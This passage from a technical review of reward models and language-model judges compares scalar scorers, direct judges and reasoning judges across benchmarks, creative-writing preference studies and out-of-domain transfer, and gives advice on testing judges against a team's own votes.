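| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one response | 92.16 → 93.43 | 79.24 → 84.42 | 86.55 → 91.77 |
| Naming the author as Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 97.74 → 96.94 | 85.68 → 83.69 | 91.20 → 93.24 |
| Assigning the author to a demographic group | 95.54 → 95.41 | 79.27 → 87.87 | 87.80 → 93.19 |
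| Adding that the author volunteers at an animal shelter, or similar | 94.70 → 95.37 | 84.10 → 89.07 | 89.19 → 93.76 |
| Padding the worse response with extra words | Not tested | 59.45 → 71.89 | 73.86 → 83.48 |

Thinking raised every average but made almost no difference on ordinary Chat. On Chat Hard, it helped in every test except the one with named authors, where consistency fell by 2 points. The average for padding covers only Chat Hard and the Reasoning section, so it doesn't show that thinking protects against long-windedness in everyday conversation.

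These figures don't measure accuracy either, since a judge that already preferred the worse response would pass the padding test by keeping the same verdict. Both modes sampled their output with some randomness, so a few verdicts would have flipped even on identical inputs.

### Long-form RewardBench

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, compared more than 20 reward models on responses of at least 200 tokens, many of them thousands of tokens long. In four of its five sections, the reward model has to pick the best of four responses, as on RewardBench 2, while the maths section uses pairs. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing an answer from supplied documents. These are nine of the 22 models in the published results, in percent:

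| Model | Type | Questions | RAG | Chat | Writing | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Scalar scorer | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language-model judge | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language-model judge | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar scorer | 59.7 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
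| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-SFT-RM-RB2 | Scalar scorer | 59.7 | 74.0 | 81.2 | 83.1 | 69.2 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language-model judge | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 | 73.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar scorer | 85.9 | 57.7 | 74.9 | 74.5 | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Language-model judge | 57.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 71.9 | 73.4 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o | Language-model judge | 46.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 | 60.9 |

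Huang and colleagues conclude that scalar scorers do better overall. A scalar scorer with only 3 billion parameters came first, but it led GPT-4.1 by just 0.3 points, and that lead comes entirely from the question-answering section. The two Skywork V2 scorers got more than 85% there, while none of the other 20 models reached 62%. Without that section, GPT-4.1 would average about 77% and the small scorer about 73%. The question-answering gap is probably due to something particular to Skywork's training rather than a general advantage of scalar scorers.

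The researchers also write that generative models reach over 90% on maths while most scalar scorers manage about 70%, and credit chain-of-thought reasoning. But only Gemini 2.5 Flash passes 90%. GPT-4.1 scores 78.4%, about the same as the 3B scorer's 78.7%. The researchers did not test any judge with reasoning switched off, so their results can't show how much of Gemini's lead comes from reasoning.

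On chat, the best scalar scorer and GPT-4.1 are less than a point apart, but the labels came from models rather than people. For every section except maths, GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt and scored the responses against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the chosen response beat the other three. The Chat scores therefore measure agreement with those two models. GPT-4o itself picked the labelled winner only 59.1% of the time when it chose directly among the four responses. Favouring longer responses may also raise a model's score, since the chosen chat responses average 2,286 tokens and the rejected ones 1,719.

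Most models fine-tuned as judges had learned to compare two responses, and they often failed to give a usable answer when given four. RISE-Judge, with 32 billion parameters, failed on 23% of items, and Skywork-Critic, with 8 billion, failed on 69%. The models did even worse when asked to score each response separately. A developer who uses such a judge for best-of-N selection should have it compare the responses two at a time.

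### Agreement with models and with people

A judge that agrees with a larger model doesn't necessarily agree with people. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 small judges on two kinds of open-ended scoring. In one, the judges rated 1,600 summaries that people had also rated. In the other, they rated 80 conversations that two much larger models had scored. The table gives the rank correlation with those scores, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation:

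| Judge | Human scores, summaries | Large models' scores, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.520 | 0.215 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.479 | 0.570 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.375 | 0.073 |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning | 0.325 | 0.372 |

In both pairs, the version trained to reason agrees much more with the large models but slightly less with people. Laddha and colleagues recommend reasoning-trained judges for open-ended scoring, but their human ratings don't support this, since plain Phi-4, the version without reasoning training, agreed with them most closely of all 16 judges. At least one of the large models, GPT-OSS-120B, also reasons before it answers, so the reasoning judges may agree with it because they share its criteria.

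The human scores are for summaries and the model scores are for conversations, so the type of task could explain the reversal. All the judges could also write up to 8,192 tokens, so even plain Phi-4 may have reasoned a little.

In the same study, 13 judges were given the correct answer to maths problems in the prompt and mostly had to compare it with a student's. Eight of them were more accurate with a ten-token verdict than with long reasoning. Having the correct answer may explain why this seems to contradict the earlier results on maths.

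### What a judge notices and what it weighs

Two judges can disagree because they assess the qualities of the responses differently or because they weight those qualities differently. Cao and colleagues separated these causes using 50,013 response pairs from 17 public datasets. For each pair, their 21 judges gave an overall verdict and separately judged which response had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy.

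In one pair of responses about the best home workout, response A explains that it depends on the person and recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer, while response B lists exercises. Of 19 judges, 8 preferred A and 11 preferred B. They noticed the same qualities but weighed them differently. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer found A more insightful.

The researchers estimated each judge's weights with a logistic regression:

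P(judge prefers A) = sigmoid(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

The value d is 1 if A has more of a quality, −1 if B does, and 0 if the judge's answer changes with the order of the responses. The weights w measure how strongly each quality predicts the overall verdict. To simplify the workout case, suppose only insight and specificity count, with weights of 0.5 and 0.8, and b is 0. The sum is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which gives A a 43% chance of winning. Swapping the two weights raises this to 57%.

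When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities, counting only judgments that stayed the same in both orders, which left about 22% of the comparisons. With a single reading of each pair, agreement was 69.5%. Even after unstable judgments were removed, agreement was lower on the qualities most closely tied to correctness, at 66.0% for the final answer and 64.2% for factual accuracy.

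So judges disagree about what they notice mainly when there is something to check, and reasoning is most likely to help there. It's harder to see how reasoning would help a judge weigh criteria the way a particular group of users does. This is an inference, because Cao and colleagues didn't compare judges with and without reasoning. *Multi-Crit* offers some support: judges fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to reason became worse at recognising trade-offs between criteria.

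Keeping each judge's answers about the 87 qualities but fitting new weights for those qualities to a dataset's own labels raised average accuracy from 66.48% to 71.97%. RM-Bench inflates this gain because the study used only pairs in which the plain response beat the elaborate one, so the weights could learn to prefer plainness. Without RM-Bench, the gain was 3.99 points.

### Predicting real votes

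Three of the 17 datasets contain votes by people who compared anonymous chatbots on Chatbot Arena. The two largest are the human-preference part of the test set from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* and a later release called Arena-140k. Here are the unadapted accuracies for four of the judges, with two other benchmarks for comparison:

| Judge | Parameters | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Human votes, earlier set | Human votes, Arena-140k |
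|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 81.2 | 89.1 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 88.3 | 92.1 | 68.8 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 85.7 | 92.4 | 66.2 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93.5 | 93.1 | 69.7 | 64.0 |

Kimi K3 is 700 times the size of the smallest judge and beats it by 12 points on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. Its lead is only 0.4 points on Arena-140k, well within the margin of error of about 3 points for 1,000 test pairs, but 6 points on the earlier votes. Across all 21 judges, average accuracy was 87.5% on RewardBench, 63.8% on the earlier votes and 60.4% on Arena-140k.

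Greater ability therefore helps a judge much less in predicting votes than in judging correctness, and the same may be true of reasoning. Some of these judges may also already be close to the limit that disagreement among voters puts on accuracy.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, looked for what the judges get wrong. They took three sets of human votes and removed prompts with objectively correct answers, leaving 27,734 pairs of responses. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the voters about 70% of the time. The researchers then used a small neural network to find recurring differences between responses, and estimated how each difference affected people's and models' choices, controlling for length.

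All three models favoured concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the opposite. People also liked advice about personal growth and resilience more than the models did. GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where it preferred the OpenAI response but people did not, the request was inappropriate, and one response fulfilled it while the other refused.

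On advice from two Reddit communities, GPT-5.1 agreed with users only about 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For questions about academic life, it favored longer, more formal answers, while users preferred shorter, casual ones. This figure needs checking, because the 21 judges in *JudgeProfile* averaged 58% on an earlier version of the same Reddit dataset.

None of these studies tested a strong scalar scorer, such as Skywork-Reward-V2, and a reasoning judge on the same new human votes, which is the comparison a developer choosing between them would want. Wang and colleagues come closest in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, where they trained both scalar and generative reward models on more than 40,000 pairs labelled by people. Their best scalar scorers reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, and they report that generative models trained on the same data performed better still.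 But those two benchmarks mostly test correctness, so the results don't show which type better predicts what people like.

### Testing a judge on a team's own votes

A team with its own preference data can test whether reasoning before judging makes a reward model more accurate for its users. It needs several hundred response pairs from real traffic, with four people voting on each pair. The same people then mark whether either response breaks the instruction or contains an error. They do this after voting so that these questions don't influence their votes.

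Agreement among the voters sets a limit on what any judge can achieve. If two people who judge the same pair agree with probability a, the best possible accuracy at predicting one person's vote is

at least a, and at most (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

When people agree 70% of the time, the limit is between 70% and 82%. It is 70% if they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 82% if they are split to the same degree on every pair. A more direct benchmark is how often the majority of three voters predicts the fourth. If the team labels each pair by majority vote instead, the limit is higher, because a majority is more predictable than one person.

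The team should measure agreement before discarding any votes. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per pair, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped pairs where those three differed by more than 2. Ratings of −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3 would become −2, −2 and −1, losing both votes for the second response. This is a sensible way to get clean training data, but the reported agreement of 0.89 (where 1 is perfect) overstates how often people agree.

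Next, the team runs one model with reasoning off and on, in both orders, and any scalar scorer it is considering. It should also include a rule that always picks the longer response, to see how much of a judge's accuracy length alone could explain. Here is an invented set of results for predicting the fourth person's vote:

| What separates the responses | Pairs | Direct judge | Reasoning judge | Longer response | Three other voters |
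|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction, or correctness | 200 | 71% | 84% | 46% | 92% |
| Manner only | 400 | 63% | 62% | 60% | 70% |

Reasoning adds 3.7 points overall, all from the first group. On manner, the judge does little better than picking the longer response, with or without reasoning, and other people predict the vote 7 or 8 points better than the judge. More reasoning is unlikely to close that gap, though information about the voters might.

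A rubric based on the qualities that best predict the team's votes supplies this information with the least compute. In *JudgeProfile*, a rubric naming six such qualities raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 2.5 points, as much as fitting new weights for those six. With 256 labels per dataset, fitting weights for all 87 qualities raised the same judge's accuracy by 1.7 points, and fine-tuning the judge raised it by 0.2. The method with all 87 qualities takes 174 calls per pair because the judge answers 87 questions in two orders. A team with thousands of votes could instead train a scalar scorer on them. With any of these methods, the team should hold out some votes for the final test.

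The team won't know in advance which group a new pair belongs to. It can ask a reasoning judge whether either response breaks the instruction or contains an error, and allow the answer "neither". Only the pairs that get "neither" then go to the scorer or rubric that reflects the users' taste.

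## Judging creative writing

Two studies of creative writing reached opposite results on whether reasoning helps. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found that judges trained to reason agreed with readers 72% of the time, compared with 78% for judges trained to answer directly. *Beyond Correctness* reports that, on its test set, WritingPreferenceBench, reward models that reason reached 81.8% accuracy and scalar scorers 52.7%. *LitBench* comes much closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, although its result may depend on how the researchers trained the reasoning judges.

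### LitBench

The stories in LitBench come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post short stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. LitBench pairs stories that answer the same prompt and counts the one with more votes as better. It has 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

Raw vote counts can mislead because older stories have had longer to collect votes and longer stories tend to get more of them. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the winner had a clear lead despite being posted later. They then removed pairs until the longer story won about half the time. This cleaning mattered more than the amount of data. A small scalar scorer levelled off at 65% accuracy when trained on 395,000 pairs that were not filtered by posting time. With 1.03 million pairs that were not balanced for length,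 it levelled off at 70% and mostly picked the longer story.

The researchers trained three types of judge on the clean pairs. The best scalar scorer reached 78%, and the best direct judge came very close. The reasoning judge writes a rationale before its verdict, which it learned to do by imitating rationales from GPT-4.1. It scored 72%.

The direct judge and the reasoning judge were trained on the same pairs and saw both stories together, so the comparison is nearly matched. The 6-point gap is also too large to be luck, since its standard error on 2,480 pairs would be only 1.4 points even if the judges never made the same mistake.

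But the two judges were trained on different targets. The direct judge trains only on the readers' choice, while the other also trains on rationales written by GPT-4.1. If a rationale has 200 tokens, the choice is one token in 201, and the rest train the judge to write like GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is not an especially good judge of these stories, since it agreed with readers only 70.2% of the time when prompted. Fein and colleagues don't say whether it was shown the winner before writing the rationales. If it wasn't, roughly 30% of them would have supported the wrong story. If it was, it was justifying results it might not have reached by itself.

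The reasoning judge generated only one rationale per pair, so a majority vote might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. The gap narrowed with larger models, as the reasoning judge improved to as high as 74% while the direct judge gained little.

A rationale might also hurt by leaving out what made one story better than the other. The researchers read 50 pairs of stories and found that winners often had a twist or a good joke, such as a tyrant queen who defeats her opponents by being absurdly polite. Losers were often dry or confusing, and one science-fiction story had too many characters. A rationale that mentions the characters but omits the joke could lead to the wrong verdict.

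### WritingPreferenceBench

WritingPreferenceBench has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses, in genres from poetry to product manuals. Language models wrote all the responses, and trained annotators scored them from 0 to 3. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response and the scores differed by at least one point. They tried to remove errors and differences in length, so that only creativity, style and emotional effect would separate the responses.

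*Beyond Correctness* describes the responses in each pair as matched for length, but the English ones are not fully matched. The preferred responses average 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and also describes them as matched for length. A rule that always picked the longer response might do fairly well on the full set, but *Beyond Correctness* doesn't report its score.

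These are the accuracies of the seven reward models, in percent:

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | Scalar scorer | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar scorer | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar scorer | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar scorer | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning judge | 56.8 | 50.3 |
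| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning judge | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning judge | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The 52.7% for scalar scorers is an average over four models and two languages, but the 81.8% is one model's score in English. Averaged the same way, the reasoning judges score about 65%, which cuts the gap from 29 points to 12. Without RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, they average 58%. That model scores 25 points higher in English than RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, which is the same size and also reasons before judging, so something other than reasoning must account for much of its score.

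Some of the figures also look wrong. AceMath-7B-RM, which NVIDIA built to score maths solutions, and Skywork's 27B scorer have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, and the same average. That is very unlikely for two such different models and suggests a copying error. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's score on English scripts is also odd. The table lists it as 85.9%, but the other models' scores imply that this section has 23 pairs. With 23 pairs, 19 correct verdicts would give 82.6% and 20 would give 87.0%.

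The small number of examples in some sections may also explain many of the large swings in accuracy between genres that the study calls catastrophic. For example, AceMath-7B-RM's 18.2% on Chinese poetry is probably two correct verdicts out of 11.

This comparison couldn't isolate the effect of reasoning even with reliable figures, because the two groups also differ in base model, training data and output layer, and the study did not include a direct judge as a control.

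The study also prompted 14 general-purpose models to pick the better response and justify the choice. Their accuracy averaged 53.9% and was almost unrelated to reasoning ability (r = 0.08). But with only 14 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The study lists DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as standard models, even though both reason before they answer, and it did not test any model with reasoning both on and off.

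### Story judges trained to reason

If imitation caused the loss on LitBench, a different training method should do better. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote rationales for them, and the researchers kept about 1,400 for which its verdict matched the screenwriters' in both orders. Their judges first imitated these rationales, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. These are the accuracies on 500 other pairs that screenwriters had labelled, in percent:

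| Base model | Scalar scorer | Reasoning judge after imitation | Reasoning judge after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.8 | 58.2 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.2 | 61.8 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 54.1 | 63.1 | 68.3 |

Reinforcement learning added 5 to 6 points, about as much as the reasoning judge lost on LitBench. This supports the idea that imitation was the problem, but the second stage also used additional pairs, which may account for some of the gain.

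The lead over the scalar scorers is harder to interpret. Again there was no direct judge, and on 500 pairs none of the three scalar scorers did clearly better than guessing. Scalar scorers did much better on LitBench, which has about ten times as many human-labelled pairs, so the three here may have had too little data. The paper is also unclear about whether these three were trained on the screenwriters' choices or only on labels from language models.

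In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained judges mainly on LitBench's training pairs. Their judge lists criteria before choosing, which for a scary story might include atmosphere and a plot twist. The 8B version scored 80.7% on LitBench. This score probably measures agreement with readers, because the comparison scores are the same ones Fein and colleagues reported for reader agreement, although a table caption describes it as agreement with other language models.

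This is slightly better than the 78% for the original direct judge, but the base model, Qwen3, is newer, and Wei and colleagues did not test a version without criteria. The judge also derives its criteria from the prompt alone, before considering either story, so it is more like a direct judge with its own rubric than a judge that reasons about the stories before choosing one.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that skill at checking correctness doesn't carry over to judging stories. It tested several existing reward models on both tasks. RM-R1-14B, which reasons before judging, beat the scalar scorer UltraRM-13B by 24 points on RM-Bench, the correctness test, but lost to it on LitBench, the story test, 65.1% to 69.8%.

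The same study trained two judges to imitate critiques written by people. Accuracy on LitBench fell from 62.8% to 60.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 67.0% to 63.8% for Gemma 3 12B. The critiques came from HelpSteer3, a general-purpose dataset, so they may have been a poor fit for fiction. Rewarding the judges for covering the points a human critic would raise worked better, giving 65.7% for Qwen3-4B and 69.6% for Gemma 3 12B. Every judge in this experiment wrote a critique, so it didn't test whether judges would be even more accurate without one.

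A model can also learn to judge stories without reasoning. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to score stories using about 100,000 pairs. When tested on picking the best of four stories, it was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o, the best prompted model, and 53.5% for Qwen3-8B before the training. However, language models ranked most of the test stories before people checked the rankings, so the labels may partly reflect the models' preferences. Only about 6,000 of the training pairs used the number of readers a story had attracted.

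### Judges that see a winner where readers do not

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) studied reasoning by the models that write stories, not by the models that judge them. It compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on 40 pairs of stories and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 on 20. Seven students of English and psychology chose the story they preferred in each pair. A panel of language-model judges rated every story on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement.

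The panel rated the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3%), while those stories received 55.2% of the human votes. On the DeepSeek pairs, the panel rated the reasoning model's story higher in 95.0% of pairs, but most readers preferred the other story, giving the reasoning model's stories 42.9% of the votes.

The readers hardly agreed with one another either. Two of them made the same overall choice 51.9% of the time, barely more than chance. By the formula in the previous section, a judge that doesn't know who is voting could predict at most about 60% of these votes. Most readers had a consistent idea of what they valued, so they weren't choosing at random, but their ideas differed. One preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 37%.

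This panel had done well in an earlier check, where its ratings correlated at 0.64 with human ratings of older stories. Those stories varied much more in quality, so good and bad ones were easier to tell apart. A judge that does well on such a set may still fail on stories that are close in quality.

The study also includes a small matched comparison of judges. Llama 3.1 70B rated the older stories with and without a chain of thought, using ten example ratings each time. These are its correlations with the human ratings:

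| Quality | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.561 | 0.499 |
| Emotional effect | 0.702 | 0.627 |
| Empathy | 0.671 | 0.658 |
| Engagement | 0.387 | 0.356 |
| Narrative complexity | 0.568 | 0.664 |
| Average | 0.578 | 0.561 |

Reasoning helped only with narrative complexity, which a judge can partly work out by analysing the plot. The other four qualities depend more on how a reader feels. With fewer than 80 stories, these differences could be due to chance, but they are what one would expect if reasoning helps mainly with qualities a judge can work out from the text.

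On the 60 new pairs, reasoning made the same model's preferences slightly less lopsided. Leaving out ties, it favoured the reasoning model's story in 87% of its comparisons on the five qualities with a chain of thought, and in 99% without one. Human readers favoured that model's story 58% of the time.

Other studies find that judges favour AI-written fiction. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language-model judge gave every AI-written story a perfect score for originality and for creativity, while human raters did not. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models did much worse when a person wrote the best story and AI wrote the others.

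### Train on readers' choices, then test reasoning

For a developer who needs a story judge, the first step is to collect choices from the intended readers and train on them. Wei and colleagues found that training raised accuracy on LitBench by 13 points for Qwen3-4B and 12 for Qwen3-8B. No study has shown a gain that large from reasoning alone, and the study that came closest to a matched comparison of trained judges with and without reasoning found that reasoning lowered accuracy.

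The readers should be the people the developer wants to please, because a judge may not work as well for others. Fein and colleagues used their scalar scorer to select the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts. Crowd workers preferred the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41%, which is a weak preference for stories at opposite ends of the ranking.

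A direct judge is a good starting point and can be small. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) trained one with 1.5 billion parameters on all of LitBench's training pairs, using a single graphics card. If the votes come from a website, the developer should correct for posting time and length, as Fein and colleagues did. A scalar scorer is the better choice for ranking many drafts, since it scores each one only once.

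Next, the developer can train the same base model on the same pairs to reason before it chooses. It is worth having the model imitate only rationales whose verdict matches the readers' choice in both orders, then training it with reinforcement learning. A third version could write only criteria before choosing, which would show whether criteria help without a longer argument. If reasoning changes 20% of the verdicts, the test needs about 1,700 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain, more than three times as many as in the screenwriters' test.

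The wording of the question also needs testing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) asked models to choose between a story and a shuffled copy of it. When asked which was "more creative", two base models picked the intact story 95% and 88% of the time. After further training, the models answered that question unreliably, and one seemed to take "creative" to mean "unusual". Even when asked which story was "better", the judges still often failed to notice when a story answered a different prompt. A developer can test judges on both shuffled stories and mismatched prompts without collecting new votes.

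A team with no votes to train on can prompt a strong general-purpose model instead, but will probably get lower accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with Reddit readers 73% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the screenwriters 62% of the time. Newer models may do better.

If reasoning doesn't improve accuracy but writers want feedback, the direct judge can choose first and a language model can explain the choice afterwards. The explanation may help a writer revise, but it might not match how the judge reached its verdict.

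## Transfer to task domains absent from training

The story judges did best when developers trained them on the intended readers' choices, but often no such data exists. A reward model trained on chat and mathematics may later have to judge legal advice or travel plans, and the developer has to guess which type of judge will stay accurate.

A reasoning judge may beat a scalar scorer because it reasons, or because its generative format gives it a different output layer and lets it read the responses side by side. Only a comparison with a direct judge, which has the same format but gives its verdict without reasoning, can separate the two explanations.

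"Out-of-distribution" is also a loose term. In their survey, Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift: responses in an unfamiliar style, questions that are harder or worded differently, and a change of subject. Most studies train on one dataset and test on another, which may change the first two but leave the subject much the same.

### The same data, with and without reasoning

In an early matched comparison, Mahan and colleagues trained a scalar scorer, a direct judge and several reasoning judges from Llama 3.1 8B on the same pairs, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench. They ran the comparison once with UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, and once with UltraInteract, which covers maths, code and logic.

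They trained the reasoning judge in three ways:

- The judge writes its own rationales and learns to imitate those that end in the right verdict.
- The judge also learns from its failures. Each training example sets a rationale that led to the right verdict against one that led to the wrong verdict.
- A model that already knows the right verdict writes a rationale to justify it, and the judge learns to imitate that.

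The method that uses failures, which the paper calls STaR-DPO, minimises

loss = −log sigmoid(β × (change for the good rationale − change for the bad one))

where "change" is how much training has raised the log-probability of that rationale and its verdict, and β is a constant. This is the scalar scorer's loss with the change in log-probability in place of the reward. It gave the best results overall, and the table uses it for the trained reasoning judge. Figures are accuracies in percent.

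| Judge | UltraFeedback, after training on it | RewardBench, same judge | UltraInteract, after training on it | RewardBench Reasoning, same judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar scorer | about 73–74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 50 |
| Direct judge | about 73–74 | 78.9 | about 94 | 70.8 |
| Reasoning judge | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 |
| Reasoning judge, untrained | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 |

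When the test pairs resembled the training data, reasoning did not improve the trained model's accuracy on UltraFeedback and lowered it by about 4 points on UltraInteract. Before training, reasoning had raised accuracy on UltraFeedback from 52.3% to 67.8%. Training raised the direct judge's accuracy by more than reasoning had, at least on pairs like those it had seen.

After training on UltraFeedback, the reasoning judge led the direct judge by 3 points on RewardBench. Most of this lead came from safety, where the reasoning judge beat the best of the other trained judges, a scorer that compares two responses together, by 9 points. If the overall score is the average of the four sections, safety accounts for at least 2.3 of the 3 points. Judges with and without rationales did about equally well on the other sections, including Reasoning. The safety gap may have arisen because UltraFeedback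 taught the judges without rationales to prefer helpful answers, even to harmful requests, but Mahan and colleagues did not test this.

Majority voting may explain the reasoning judge's lead over the direct judge just as well. The reasoning judge's score comes from majority votes over 32 rationales, and Mahan and colleagues report that voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench. Without voting, the reasoning judge would have scored about 78%, slightly below the direct judge.

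The advantage of reasoning after training on UltraInteract is harder to attribute to other causes. The reasoning judge beat the direct judge by 16 points on RewardBench Reasoning, and voting added only about 5. The scalar scorer was almost perfect on its own dataset but did worse than guessing on RewardBench Reasoning. It had presumably learned a cue that is reversed on RewardBench, where correct maths solutions tend to be shorter.

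UltraInteract included maths and code, so testing on them changed only the source of the problems and solutions. The other sections of RewardBench, on chat and safety, are closer to a real change of domain. On those sections, the trained reasoning judge scored 75.0%, compared with 78.0% for the same model before training. The other trained judges lost more, but a developer who needed a judge for chat would still have done better to skip the maths training and prompt the original model.

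### Rationales from another model

Transfer also depends on how a reasoning judge learned to reason. Judges trained to imitate rationales from a model that had been given the answer matched STaR-DPO on both training datasets, but scored below the untrained judge on RewardBench.

Training on rationales by GPT-4 had a similar effect. A judge trained only on these scored 70.5% on RewardBench, while one trained on its own rationales scored about 77%. A judge trained for one round on GPT-4's rationales and then for two rounds on its own improved from 69.6% to 78.3%. Mahan and colleagues suggest that a judge can copy another model's reasoning on familiar pairs but writes something different on new ones, where its training no longer helps. The same weakness may have affected the LitBench judge that imitated GPT-4.1.

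Another of their results doesn't fit this explanation. With first-round rationales from Llama 3.1 70B, the judge scored 77.1% on RewardBench. After two rounds of training on its own rationales, it scored 63.4%. Mahan and colleagues call this "somewhat worse generalization", which understates a loss of almost 14 points. Training a judge on its own reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee good transfer. Accuracy on UltraFeedback didn't reveal the problem, since it fell by less than a point over the same rounds.

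### Better transfer without any reasoning

The judge format can help by itself. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compares scalar scorers with direct judges that wrote no rationale, both trained on the same 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. HHH-Alignment, the third test in the table, covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Base model | Judge | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
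|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar scorer | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct judge | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Scalar scorer | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Direct judge | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GRAM | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

At both model sizes, the plain direct judge lost 2.5 to 3 points on familiar data and gained 6 on RewardBench. The 8B model gained in all four RewardBench sections, from 4.7 points on Safety to 7.9 on Chat. The 6-point gain is twice the advantage that reasoning gave Mahan and colleagues' judge after training on UltraFeedback.

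Wang and colleagues think that the ranking loss gives a scalar scorer such a strong signal that it overfits, while the direct judge has a harder and noisier task and so learns something more general. Their own algebra makes the loss an unlikely culprit. If z is the model's raw score for a letter before conversion to a probability, and A is the better response, the direct judge's loss works out as

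loss = −log sigmoid(z(A) − z(B)) + ε × (z(A) − z(B))

When ε is zero, as it is for the plain direct judge, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The two types minimise nearly the same quantity, so the difference more likely comes from the output layer or from processing the responses together. The pairwise scorer in Mahan and colleagues' study also processed both responses together, but the direct judge beat it on RewardBench, which is weak evidence that the difference comes from the output layer.

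GRAM adds two things to the direct judge's training. The model first learns to write pairs of responses to each prompt, which requires no preference labels. It then trains on preference labels, treating each as 90% certain (ε = 0.1) to discourage overconfidence. Together, these changes added about 5 points on RewardBench at both model sizes, without any reasoning.

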